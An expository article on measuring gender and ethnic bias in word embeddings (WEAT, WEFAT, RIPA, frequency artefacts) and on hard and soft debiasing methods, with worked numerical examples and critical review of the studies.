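| European American / African American names from the IAT | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| European American / African American names from the résumé experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
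| The same names | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | – | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

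The scores of 0.72 for people and 1.81 for GloVe don't mean that the embedding is more than twice as biased as people about careers and families. The 0.72 comes from 39,000 visitors to a website, who differed a great deal among themselves, and the 1.81 comes from 16 first names.

The two embeddings give similar results on the gender tests, which use common words and names. Their results differ much more on ethnicity, and the age effect disappears in word2vec. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller news corpus, where many of the names are rare and so have noisy vectors. That is plausible, but it also means that the ethnicity and age results depend more on one embedding than the gender results do. The test's scores also depend on word frequency and on who picks the words.

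The long list of unpleasant words contains "jail" and "poverty", which newspapers may well print near African American names when reporting on inequality. The shorter list contains neither and instead has words such as "agony", "nasty" and "awful". GloVe's effect size falls from 1.50 to 1.28 with the shorter lists, so those two words cannot account for most of the effect.

All ten associations appeared in GloVe, and Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the statistics of language may reflect every implicit human bias. But the team tested only associations that psychologists had already documented in people, using the psychologists' existing word lists, so the tests could not have found a bias that embeddings have and people lack.

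The team also argues that before psychologists offer an elaborate account of how prejudice passes between generations, they must rule out that people absorb it just by learning how others use words. In her blog post, Bryson is more careful about how far the evidence goes. She says the experiment shows that children could learn prejudice this way, but not that they do.

### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

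Two rows of the table use names from a study of real employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. For a typical advertisement, they chose two stronger and two weaker résumés that suited the job, then randomly picked one of each to carry an African American name. Caliskan and colleagues describe the résumés as identical, but the four sent to one employer were different. The groups are comparable because the names were assigned at random.

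The economists chose the names with the most lopsided ratio between Black and White babies on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race they would attribute to each name. "Maurice" and "Jerome" failed this check and were left out, although both are distinctively African American in the birth records.

Applicants with White names got callbacks (phone calls or e-mails inviting them to an interview) for 9.65% of their résumés, compared with 6.45% for applicants with African American names, a ratio of 1.5. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a White name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience would. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

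Employers treated White and African American applicants equally for 88% of the advertisements, nearly always by calling none of the four applicants. They favoured the White applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and the African American applicants for 3.5%.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge their study's limits. A callback is not a job offer, some employers may not have noticed the names, and many African Americans do not have a distinctive name. Names can also suggest social class. To check this, they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship.

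In follow-up work, Bertrand and Mullainathan argued that implicit bias helps to explain the gap. Caliskan and colleagues present their two rows as further evidence for that idea, since the names that drew fewer callbacks are also less associated with pleasant words in web text. The link is weak because the employers were people reading faxed résumés in 2001 and 2002, and WEAT compares the two groups of names as wholes. A sharper test would be to check whether, among the African American names, those with the lowest association scores also received the fewest callbacks. The two rows do show that a program built on these vectors would start with different associations for Emily and Lakisha, so a crude scorer of film reviews, for instance, could give a sentence a lower score because of the name in it.

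### Women's share of fifty occupations

For pleasantness there is no fact about the world to check the vectors against. For gender and work there is, and the team devised a second method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), to use it. It has only one set of target words, here occupations, and gives each one a score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B)

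With female terms as A and male terms as B, a positive score means that the occupation's name is more closely associated with the female terms than the male ones. The team compared the scores of 50 occupations with the percentage of women in each, using 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because GloVe had no vectors for phrases, they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations that could not be shortened sensibly.

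The Pearson correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A straight line therefore accounts for 81% of the variation (0.90 squared). A similar comparison with the 1990 census, using 50 names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly" and "Jamie", gave a correlation of 0.84.

So the embedding's gender associations for jobs closely match the actual labour market. The correlation is higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found between their projections and crowd workers' stereotypes, although the two studies used different embeddings, occupations and kinds of correlation. A high correlation does not rule out exaggeration. It would be just as high if the embedding doubled every gender difference between occupations, such as the one between nurses and mechanics.

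Bryson reports that the worst response she got to the paper was that it had proved prejudices true. She answers that some biases reflect parts of historical reality and others are false. Psychologists have found that people associate good things with the right hand and bad things with the left far more easily than the reverse, though almost nobody in Europe has believed for centuries that the left side of the body is bad. She suggests that the occupation result makes it credible that stereotypes are regularities that a society has decided it wants to change.

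### The test on newer models

WEAT is now a standard test, with versions for sentences, images, speech and video. The same formula also works for text embedding models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared 20 job postings in "agentic" language, the vocabulary of drive and leadership, with 20 in "communal" language, the vocabulary of care and cooperation. In two current embedding models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen3, the agentic postings were closer to male terms than the communal postings were, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The test worked on both bare job titles and full descriptions. The paper's main experiments concern chat models, which are separate systems, so it treats these scores as indirect support rather than an explanation of the chat models' behavior.

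*RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) adapts the WEAT to generative models. It gives the model a short phrase stating that a target word is associated with something, and records how probable each attribute word is as the next word. It then scales these probabilities to add up to one across all the attribute words, and uses them in the WEAT formula in place of cosines. All ten associations came out in the expected direction in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and a chat version of Mistral-7B. The team had tuned the wording of the phrase on GPT-2 by comparing its output with human associations, so the Mistral results are more independent. All three models are far behind those of late 2026, and the experiment does not show whether current chatbots would give the same results.

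A high cosine may also mean less in some models than in others. Randomly chosen vectors have an average cosine of 0.997 in GPT-2, because nearly all of its vectors lie in one narrow cone, compared with 0.19 in a GloVe embedding. WEAT's subtractions would cancel this effect if it added the same amount to every cosine. But a few directions with very large variation can dominate the cosine, and they may not necessarily affect all four word sets equally.

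Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten tests on seven models before and after the correction. More than 30% of the 70 results changed from significant to not significant or the reverse, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. A single WEAT score from a model like GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence for or against bias, unless the result holds after such a correction.

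### Compensating for bias instead of deleting it

Caliskan and colleagues believe that a system has to compensate for bias in how it acts, because nobody can completely remove bias from the meaning of words. They also gave practical reasons in their 2016 draft. What counts as prejudice changes over time and between cultures, so it is hard to write down as an instruction. They offer the stigma attached to mental illness as an example, and ask who would decide whether to remove it from an embedding. How to handle bias also depends on the task. Gender associations of occupations would be harmful in a program that judges job applicants, but a historian would want them in a program that infers from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

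The draft expressed scepticism about debiasing, comparing it to fairness through blindness, because the program loses information about the world and prejudice can still return through words that stand in for the deleted ones. The version in *Science* dropped this criticism and called the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues complementary. It recommends that developers state explicitly which behaviour is acceptable, either as mathematical conditions on a system's decisions or as rules in a separate part of the system. In *Biased bots*, Princeton Engineering's announcement of the paper, Narayanan likewise advises deciding openly which biases a system may act on, rather than trying to "sanitize or eliminate" them.

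Bryson gives the example of a phone keyboard, which learns from ordinary usage which word is likely to come next but never completes certain words, because its makers decided that a wrong guess would be offensive. A list of forbidden words is easy to write, but the makers of a program that ranks applicants by score would have to define a fair set of scores before they could add a rule to enforce it. The team also did not test the claim that deleting associations must damage meaning, since they measured associations and never removed any.

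## Do the measured associations reflect the world, or the way they are measured?

In GloVe, the gender scores of fifty occupations closely matched the share of women in them. Assuming that vectors reflect what people wrote about a group, social scientists have tried to use embeddings trained on old books to trace how attitudes changed in decades when hardly anyone ran surveys. But other researchers have found that the scores also depend on how often the chosen words occur and who chose them, and that these factors affect the scores more for some groups than for others.

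### A century of American books

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, analysed nine existing word2vec embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The text came from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For the present day, they used the Google News embedding. Their measure averages the vectors of words for women ("she", "mother", "niece") into one vector f, and those of words for men into another vector m. The score of a word w is the difference between two straight-line distances:

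bias(w) = |w − m| − |w − f|

A positive score means the word is nearer to the women's vector. With w = (0.6, 0.8), m = (1, 0) and f = (0, 1), w is 0.89 from m and 0.63 from f, so the score is 0.26. Using cosines instead of distances barely changes the results.

The team compared these scores with census figures and old surveys of stereotypes. The table gives r², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for.

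| What the team compared with the embedding scores | r² |
|---|---|
| Share of women in each occupation, 2015 | 0.499 |
| The same, professional occupations only | 0.595 |
| Share of women in each occupation, decade by decade | at least 0.123 |
| Share of Hispanic workers in each occupation, 2010 | 0.279 |
| Share of Asian workers in each occupation, 2010 | 0.065 |
| Ratings of 230 adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 |
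| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | 0.146 |
| Change in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | 0.472 |

The fit for women is good in Google News but much weaker in two other embeddings. The 2017 preprint of *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, reported an r² of 0.127 for GloVe vectors trained on web pages and 0.085 for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, compared with 0.462 for Google News by the same calculation. Yet Caliskan and colleagues, who also used GloVe vectors trained on web pages, found an r² of 0.81. The two teams used different occupations, gender words and formulas, and these choices can apparently turn a weak fit into a very strong one.

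The scores also correlate more strongly with people's opinions than with the makeup of the workforce. For a smaller set of occupations, stereotype ratings from Bolukbasi's crowd workers accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding's scores, and the census shares for 45%. If two jobs employ the same share of women, the one nearer to women in the embedding tends to be the one people consider more feminine.

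A single line relating scores to census shares fits all nine decades almost as well as a model with a separate level for each decade (r² of 0.236 against 0.298), so a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in 1910 as in 1990. On average, occupations moved closer to the words for women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered them. But in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men.

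### From "barbaric" to "passive"

For ethnicity, the team used 20 common surnames per group. The Asian surnames are mostly Chinese, such as Wong, Chen and Huang. They had to leave out Black Americans because their procedure produced almost the same surnames for Black and White Americans.

In the 1910 embedding, the adjectives most associated with the Asian surnames, compared with the White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". In the 1990 embedding they included "inhibited", "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". Garg and colleagues compared the adjectives' scores in neighbouring decades and found significant breaks between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. They link the earlier break to the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration, and the later one to the emergence of a second generation. The scores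 for Hispanic surnames changed more gradually. Individual words are noisy evidence, and the 1990 top ten, for example, contains both "passive" and "active".

Associations with women changed most between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Since the 1960s, adjectives such as "intelligent" and "logical" have slowly become more associated with women, at a rate that would make them gender-neutral a little after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend.

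The best evidence that the ethnic shift is real comes from surveys of Princeton students in 1933, 1951 and 1969 about which adjectives fitted Chinese people. Adjectives that gained support between 1933 and 1969 had generally moved closer to the Chinese surnames in the embeddings. But this comparison covers at most 15 adjectives and the students of one university, and the ratings from individual surveys matched the embeddings much less well than the changes in ratings did.

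### Other languages and schoolbooks

Stańczak and Augenstein found that most work on gender bias in language software covers English or a few other languages with plenty of text. In 2023, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* covered many more by translating the word lists of the Implicit Association Test. It applied the WEAT to embeddings trained on Wikipedia in 82 languages and on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, in 75. Stereotypes linking men with careers, mathematics and science were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. Any such comparison has to rule out the possibility that the associations are weaker in some languages only because less text makes their vectors noisier.

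*Sexist textbooks*, a 2024 study of 1,255 books from 34 countries, used word2vec alongside a simple count of how often an occupation and a gendered word appear in the same sentence. The count is easier to check but produces obvious errors, such as counting "he went to the doctor" as a mention of a male doctor.

The method has also been applied beyond gender and ethnicity. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes how Kurdi and colleagues scored 20 social groups, including Muslims, Christians and the unemployed, for warmth and competence in 600 billion tokens of online text. One psychological theory predicts that these two stereotypes are unrelated or even opposed. In the embedding, however, groups nearer to "friendly" were also nearer to "smart", and the Implicit Association Test showed the same pattern. Both methods may mostly detect whether people like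 a group. "Friendly" and "smart" are also both positive words, and positive words are more common than negative ones, which is a serious problem for the WEAT.

### Black names on Twitter

*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) compared 214 metropolitan areas in the United States using 1.12 billion tweets. Many areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding on their own, so the team trained one word2vec model on about a million tweets from all areas together, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the WEAT on every copy, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study. A higher score means Black names have more negative associations than White names.

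The next table shows how these scores relate to five other measures of prejudice and segregation in the same areas. The first column of figures contains ordinary correlations, and the others control for other variables. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls (poverty, education, population and others) | Black share of population | Frequency of Black names |
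|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Stated warmth towards White over Black Americans | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment among White residents | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| White residents' opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five correlations are significant, but three have the wrong sign. Tweets from areas with more racial resentment showed less bias against Black names. How often Black names occur relative to White ones seems to explain this, since no significant relationship remained once the team controlled for it (last column). People mention Black names less where fewer Black people live, and those areas get high WEAT scores.

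Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the original correlations were spurious. This is convincing for implicit bias, where the figure drops from 0.23 to 0.06, but less so for segregation, where adding name frequency to the standard controls leaves it at −0.12. The regression alone also can't settle whether the correlations are spurious, because controlling for name frequency would hide any real tendency of people with few Black neighbours to write about Black people more negatively. Experiments on meaningless text provide better evidence for an artefact.

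### How a rare name comes to look unpleasant

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no pair of words should have been more similar than any other. Yet in word2vec, GloVe and fastText, the similarity of two words still depended on how common they were. Frequent words had high cosine similarity with one another under every setting the team tried.

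The effect builds up during training. Word vectors start at random positions, and the program has few chances to move a rare word's vector, so after one pass through the text that vector is probably still close to where it started. The vectors of common words move much more. With each further pass, frequency affects the positions more strongly, until the vectors differ mainly by word frequency.

Van Loon and colleagues add that people use positive words more often than negative ones. In GloVe, words of similar frequency tend to lie close together, so a common name can end up near pleasant words partly because both are common, and a rare name may end up near the rarer, unpleasant words.

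Suppose the first number in a word's vector reflects only its frequency and the second only its meaning. A common name has the vector (4, 3), and a rare name with the same meaning has (0, 3). "Pleasant" is (3, 4) and "unpleasant" is (0, 4). The common name has a cosine of 0.96 with "pleasant" and 0.60 with "unpleasant", so its association score is the difference, 0.36. The rare name has cosines of 0.80 and 1.00, so its score is −0.20. The WEAT would show a bias against the rare name even if nobody had ever written anything bad about it.

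To test the effect on real text, Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia, which made the word rarer without changing the kinds of words that appear around it. They retrained the embeddings and scored thousands of words by their closeness to "she" and "he". In GloVe, common words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". They found similar results for ethnicity when they changed the frequency of "european" and kept that of "african" nearly constant.

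The most extreme versions of this experiment cut "he" from nearly twelve million occurrences to ten thousand. In the real Wikipedia, "he" is only about three times as common as "she", so the distortion should be much smaller, but it doesn't disappear. A companion paper, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023), applied the usual lists of male and female words to shuffled text and found that common words leaned male on average. In GloVe, rare words leaned female.

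That paper also tests a measure that uses no vectors:

log (P(w | female words) / P(w | male words))

P(w | female words) is the probability that a word near a female word is w. If "nurse" makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near female words and 10 of every 100,000 near male words, the score is the log of the ratio, log 3, or about 1.1. This score did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. It counts only direct co-occurrence, so it misses the second-order associations that embeddings pick up, and it is noisy for rare words.

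### Making a door masculine

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that word frequency can also distort the cosine itself. Suppose that "door" is equally associated with "masculine" and "feminine" in the corpus. If the embedding reproduces the corpus statistics perfectly, then under the proof's assumptions the dot product of "door" with each of the two words is the same. But the cosine also divides by the lengths of the word vectors, which depend on how frequent the words are. If the vector for "door" has length 2, those for "masculine" and "feminine" have lengths 4 and 5, and both dot products are 4, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. The WEAT would then measure an association of 0.1 where the text has none. It gives a neutral word a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent.

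The proof also covers tests with a single word in each set. Because these tests have only two target words, the effect size (d) is always at its limit, 2 or −2, however small the difference in association. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man", and d is 2 both times. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, d is 2 although the underlying difference is only 0.001.

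Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant because the formula gives p = 0, but two words can be split in only two ways, so the usual way of counting gives p = 0.5. The example is a good reason not to trust the effect size alone, but it does not prove that a designer can get any result they want from a test with eight or more words per set. Researchers kept using the test. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) counted 34 papers from leading conferences that had used the WEAT or its sentence version since January of that year.

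The alternative that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, the relational inner product association (RIPA), takes the dot product of a word's unscaled vector with a gender direction of length one. For one pair of words x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

If a word2vec embedding reproduces its corpus perfectly, the RIPA score of a word w for the word pair x and y is a multiple of log (P(w | x) / P(w | y)), the same kind of ratio that Valentini's group calculates from counts. RIPA can therefore compare the gender association in the text with the one in the embedding. In a word2vec embedding of Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were about as gendered as in the text, with an average association, ignoring direction, of 0.119 in the embedding and 0.125 in the text. For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding, and the female association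 of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this amplification to second-order learning, which fits the explanation of how "nurse" ends up near "woman". But they took the stereotyped words from analogies that another embedding generated, which may have favoured words whose associations embeddings exaggerate.

They also expected that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would hardly affect RIPA, but Zhang and colleagues found that the replacement did affect it. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) reports RIPA scores for direct bias but not for indirect bias, partly because the scores depend so much on the choice of word pairs.

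### Which words stand for women?

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of such words, called seed sets, from 18 well-known papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research. Some lists already contain the stereotype they are supposed to measure. One for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work includes "mom".

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies do. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results for romance, but the results for history and biography varied so widely that the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. The literature includes lists of family words such as "sister" and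 "daughter" as well as a list that starts with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny", so the disagreement is unsurprising.

The results also varied in the Google News embedding, which was trained on much more text than these corpora contain and so has less noisy vectors.

Antoniak and Mimno also ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction meant to separate two word lists, then calculated how far apart the lists were in that ranking. A score of 1 means complete separation. Lists of male and female relatives scored 0.909, and lists of words such as "asian" and "caucasian" scored 0.910. Black and White surnames scored only 0.050, because lists based on census data share names such as Harris and Robinson, so the direction between them captures almost no difference between the groups. The surname result does not apply to distinctive first names such as Lakisha and Emily.

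### Gender words hold up better than names

The ranking of occupations by gender holds up best under these tests. "Nurse" leans female in embeddings trained by different methods on different corpora, and also in RIPA's estimate from the text alone. Word frequency cannot easily explain why "nurse" and "engineer" lean in opposite directions. The WEAT results for mathematics and science are fairly safe too, because the test subtracts the scores of the arts words. If "he" being more common than "she" shifts both lists equally towards men, the subtraction removes that shift.

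The zero point is less reliable. Garg and colleagues found that evenly mixed occupations leaned male in every decade, but they may partly have measured the same lean that common words show in shuffled text. Part of the shift towards women since the 1950s could also come from "she" becoming more common relative to "he". The career–family result from 2017 relies on first names, so it is more exposed to these effects than the other gender results.

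In the ethnic comparisons of occupations, "professor" and "janitor" are both measured against the same surnames, so the surnames' frequency alone cannot determine the order of the occupations. Frequency therefore does not undermine the moderate fit for Hispanic workers, though the fit for Asian workers was already weak. The change from "barbaric" to "passive" is harder to judge. If Asian surnames became more common in American books over the century, that alone could have moved their vectors away from rare, harsh adjectives. Garg and colleagues checked that the quality of the name vectors stayed about the same over time, but that does not rule out this explanation. The match with the Princeton surveys suggests that at least part of the change was real.

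Comparisons of Black and White first names are the most vulnerable to errors from word frequency because the names on one list can be rarer than those on the other. Subtracting one list's associations from the other's then preserves the error instead of cancelling it. Rare names also have noisy vectors. RIPA does not solve the problem because it relies on word pairs, and the names do not come in pairs.

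The Twitter study explains differences between regions, not why Black names had more negative associations overall, so it does not refute the 2017 result. Van Loon and colleagues advise researchers to control for name frequency or train embeddings in a way that removes its influence. Researchers could check the 2017 result directly by deleting random sentences containing the more common names until both lists occur equally often, then retraining the embedding and running the test again.

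## How does debiasing an embedding work?

Measurements of gender associations in common words such as "nurse" are more reliable than most others, and researchers tried to remove these associations first. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) credits the earliest debiasing algorithm to Ben Schmidt, who in 2015 deleted several gender dimensions from word vectors, one for each gendered pair. This removes gender from "queen" as well as "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep it in "queen", so their main method, hard debiasing, treats gender-neutral and gender-specific words differently.

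### Hard debiasing in three steps

The first step finds the bias subspace B, the part of the vector space that captures the bias. For gender, B is usually a single line, the gender direction g. Before finding it, the program centres each word pair, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". These words all refer to people, and without centring, the strongest direction could reflect that shared meaning instead of the difference within each pair.

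The second step, neutralizing, deletes the gender part of every neutral word and stretches the rest back to length one:

w′ = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

Here w_B is the projection of w onto B, which for a single direction g is (w · g) g. Suppose gender is the first of three axes, with female words on the positive side, and nurse = (0.4, 0.917, 0). Subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 0.917, 0), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1, 0). If she = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the cosine of "nurse" with "she" falls from 0.97 to 0.8, and its cosine with "he" rises from 0.49 to 0.8.

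Real pairs are rarely mirror images like "he" and "she" in this example. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side, with "female" further along. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases such as "male nurse" cause this. With female = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and male = (0.28, 0.96, 0), the neutralized "nurse" has a cosine of 0.80 with "female" and 0.96 with "male", so it still isn't equally near to both.

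The third step, equalizing, fixes this. The program takes the midpoint μ of the pair, removes its gender part to get ν = μ − μ_B, and gives each of the two words the vector

w′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (w_B − μ_B) / |w_B − μ_B|

In the example, μ = (0.44, 0.88, 0) and ν = (0, 0.88, 0). "Female" becomes (0.475, 0.88, 0) and "male" becomes (−0.475, 0.88, 0). The two words now differ only in gender, and "nurse" has a cosine of 0.88 with both.

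Subtracting μ_B centres the pair again, this time along the gender direction. Without this step, the program would only rescale each word's gender part. The gender parts of "male" and "female" are both positive, so the two words would get the same vector, and the embedding could no longer solve the analogy "father is to male as mother is to female".

These steps guarantee that every neutral word is equally far from both members of every equalized pair. A neutral word has no component in B, and the difference between two equalized words lies entirely in B, so the dot product of the neutral word and that difference is zero. "Babysit" ends up as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother", and as close to "guy" as to "gal", though it can still be closer to the first pair than to the second. The guarantee does not cover the distance between two neutral words, such as "nurse" and "receptionist",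 and much of the later criticism of the method starts with these distances.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if an embedding reproduces its corpus statistics perfectly, the projection in the second step has the same effect as training on a corpus in which each word is equally associated with both halves of every gendered pair. This result requires that the vectors keep their original lengths and that the projection remove every direction spanned by the pairs' differences. The 2016 method rescales the vectors and normally removes only the first principal component. The result also covers only the pairs that define the subspace, so debiasing with man–woman guarantees nothing about policeman–policewoman.

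Kresin and colleagues found that deleting each additional direction moved the vectors further from their original positions and tended to leave words with fewer of their original nearest neighbours.

### Which words are neutral?

Gender-specific words are much rarer than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific words and treated the rest as neutral. They searched the definitions in WordNet, a dictionary database, for words such as "female", "brother" and "wife", then went through the matches by hand. When in doubt, they counted a word as neutral, as they did with "vest", although its definition mentions men. They ended up with 218 gender-specific words out of 26,377, including "he", "ballerina", "beard" and "feminism".

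To cover all three million entries in the Google News embedding, the team trained a linear classifier on this list, which brought the total number of gender-specific words to 6,449. The classifier labelled well over 99% of words correctly, but a program that labelled every word neutral would also achieve that. Its accuracy was 95% when gender-specific and neutral words were given equal weight as groups. Its F-score, which also penalises false alarms among the many neutral words, was only 0.63 out of 1.

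Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on the extended list. They also report that "godfather" is missing, although it is among the 218 words printed in the 2016 paper. When they used the list to debias a Wikipedia embedding, only 16.5% of the strongly gendered appropriate analogies remained, compared with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. They attribute this result to the list rather than to the projection.

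An alternative way to choose which words to neutralize computes two directions, one from pairs such as man–woman and one from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife. It neutralizes a word only if its projection on the second direction is larger than its projection on the first. This kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The rule has an advantage in a test on stereotyped pairs because it uses such pairs as input. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of which words to neutralize matters at least as much as the geometry.

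A word's link to gender can be partly definition and partly stereotype, and no list of words can separate the two. *OSCaR* (2020) points out that projection also changes how "pregnant", which is not among the 218 words, relates to "female" and "mother". This could make it harder for a program to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

### The cost of equalizing, and a softer version

Equalizing also removes real differences in meaning. "To grandfather a regulation" means to exempt existing cases from a new rule, and nobody says "to grandmother a regulation". A program that predicts text should assign the first phrase a higher probability, but after equalizing, the vectors for "grandfather" and "grandmother" differ only in gender and no longer reflect this difference in usage.

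For such uses, Bolukbasi and colleagues offer soft debiasing, which replaces neutralizing and equalizing with one compromise. It looks for a matrix T, to be applied to every word, that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

The columns of W are the vectors of all words, and those of N are the vectors of the neutral words. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is small if T preserves the dot product of every pair of words, and the second is small if the neutral words have little overlap with the gender direction. The parameter λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A very large λ removes the gender part of the neutral words completely, as neutralizing does.

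If the vocabulary contains only "nurse", with the same vector as before, and T can only shrink the gender axis, the best T reduces the gender component from 0.4 to 0.27 with λ = 0.2, the value the team used. With λ = 2, it falls to 0.11. The first term has an entry for every pair of words, but the second has only one for every neutral word, so the same λ has less effect in a larger vocabulary, and a value that works for one embedding may not work for another.

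Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, use a simpler adjustable method. They subtract a fraction θ of the gender part of a word's vector, from 0 (no debiasing) to 1 (full neutralizing), and let the user set θ for each category of words. In Japanese vectors trained on Wikipedia, debiasing changed how a program classified words much more in some categories than in others.

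### The 2016 evaluation

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 new she–he pairs from the hard-debiased embedding and showed them to crowd workers. The workers judged 9 pairs (6%) to be stereotyped, down from 29 (19%) before debiasing, while the number they judged appropriate stayed about the same. The debiased embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

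The drop is partly built into the test. After equalizing, "he" and "she" differ only along the gender direction, and two neutralized words do not differ in that direction at all. A pair such as nurse–surgeon therefore scores exactly zero and cannot appear in the test's results, even if the embedding still associates the two words with gender in other ways. All nine remaining stereotyped pairs, such as hostess–bartender and maid–housekeeper, contain a word from the list of 218. The result confirms that the algorithm works as its formulas specify, but it provides little evidence about associations outside the gender direction.

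The team also repeated the softball–football comparison. "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest to softball, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up. "Bookkeeper" was still among the five, in fourth place.

To check that the vectors were still useful, the team ran two tests that compare the cosines between word vectors with people's ratings of word similarity, and a third test that uses analogies. Higher scores are better on all three.

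| Google News embedding, 26,377 words | Similarity (RG) | Similarity (WS) | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

Such small changes are plausible, since neutralizing removes one dimension out of 300 and most words have only a small component along it. But Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, found larger losses with GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. After hard debiasing, the WS score fell from 0.637 to 0.537 and analogy accuracy from 62% to 56%. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, also debiased GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and found a drop of less than one point on WS and none on the same analogies. The losses that Dev and Phillips measured are therefore not inevitable with this algorithm, and may come from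 their word lists or implementation.

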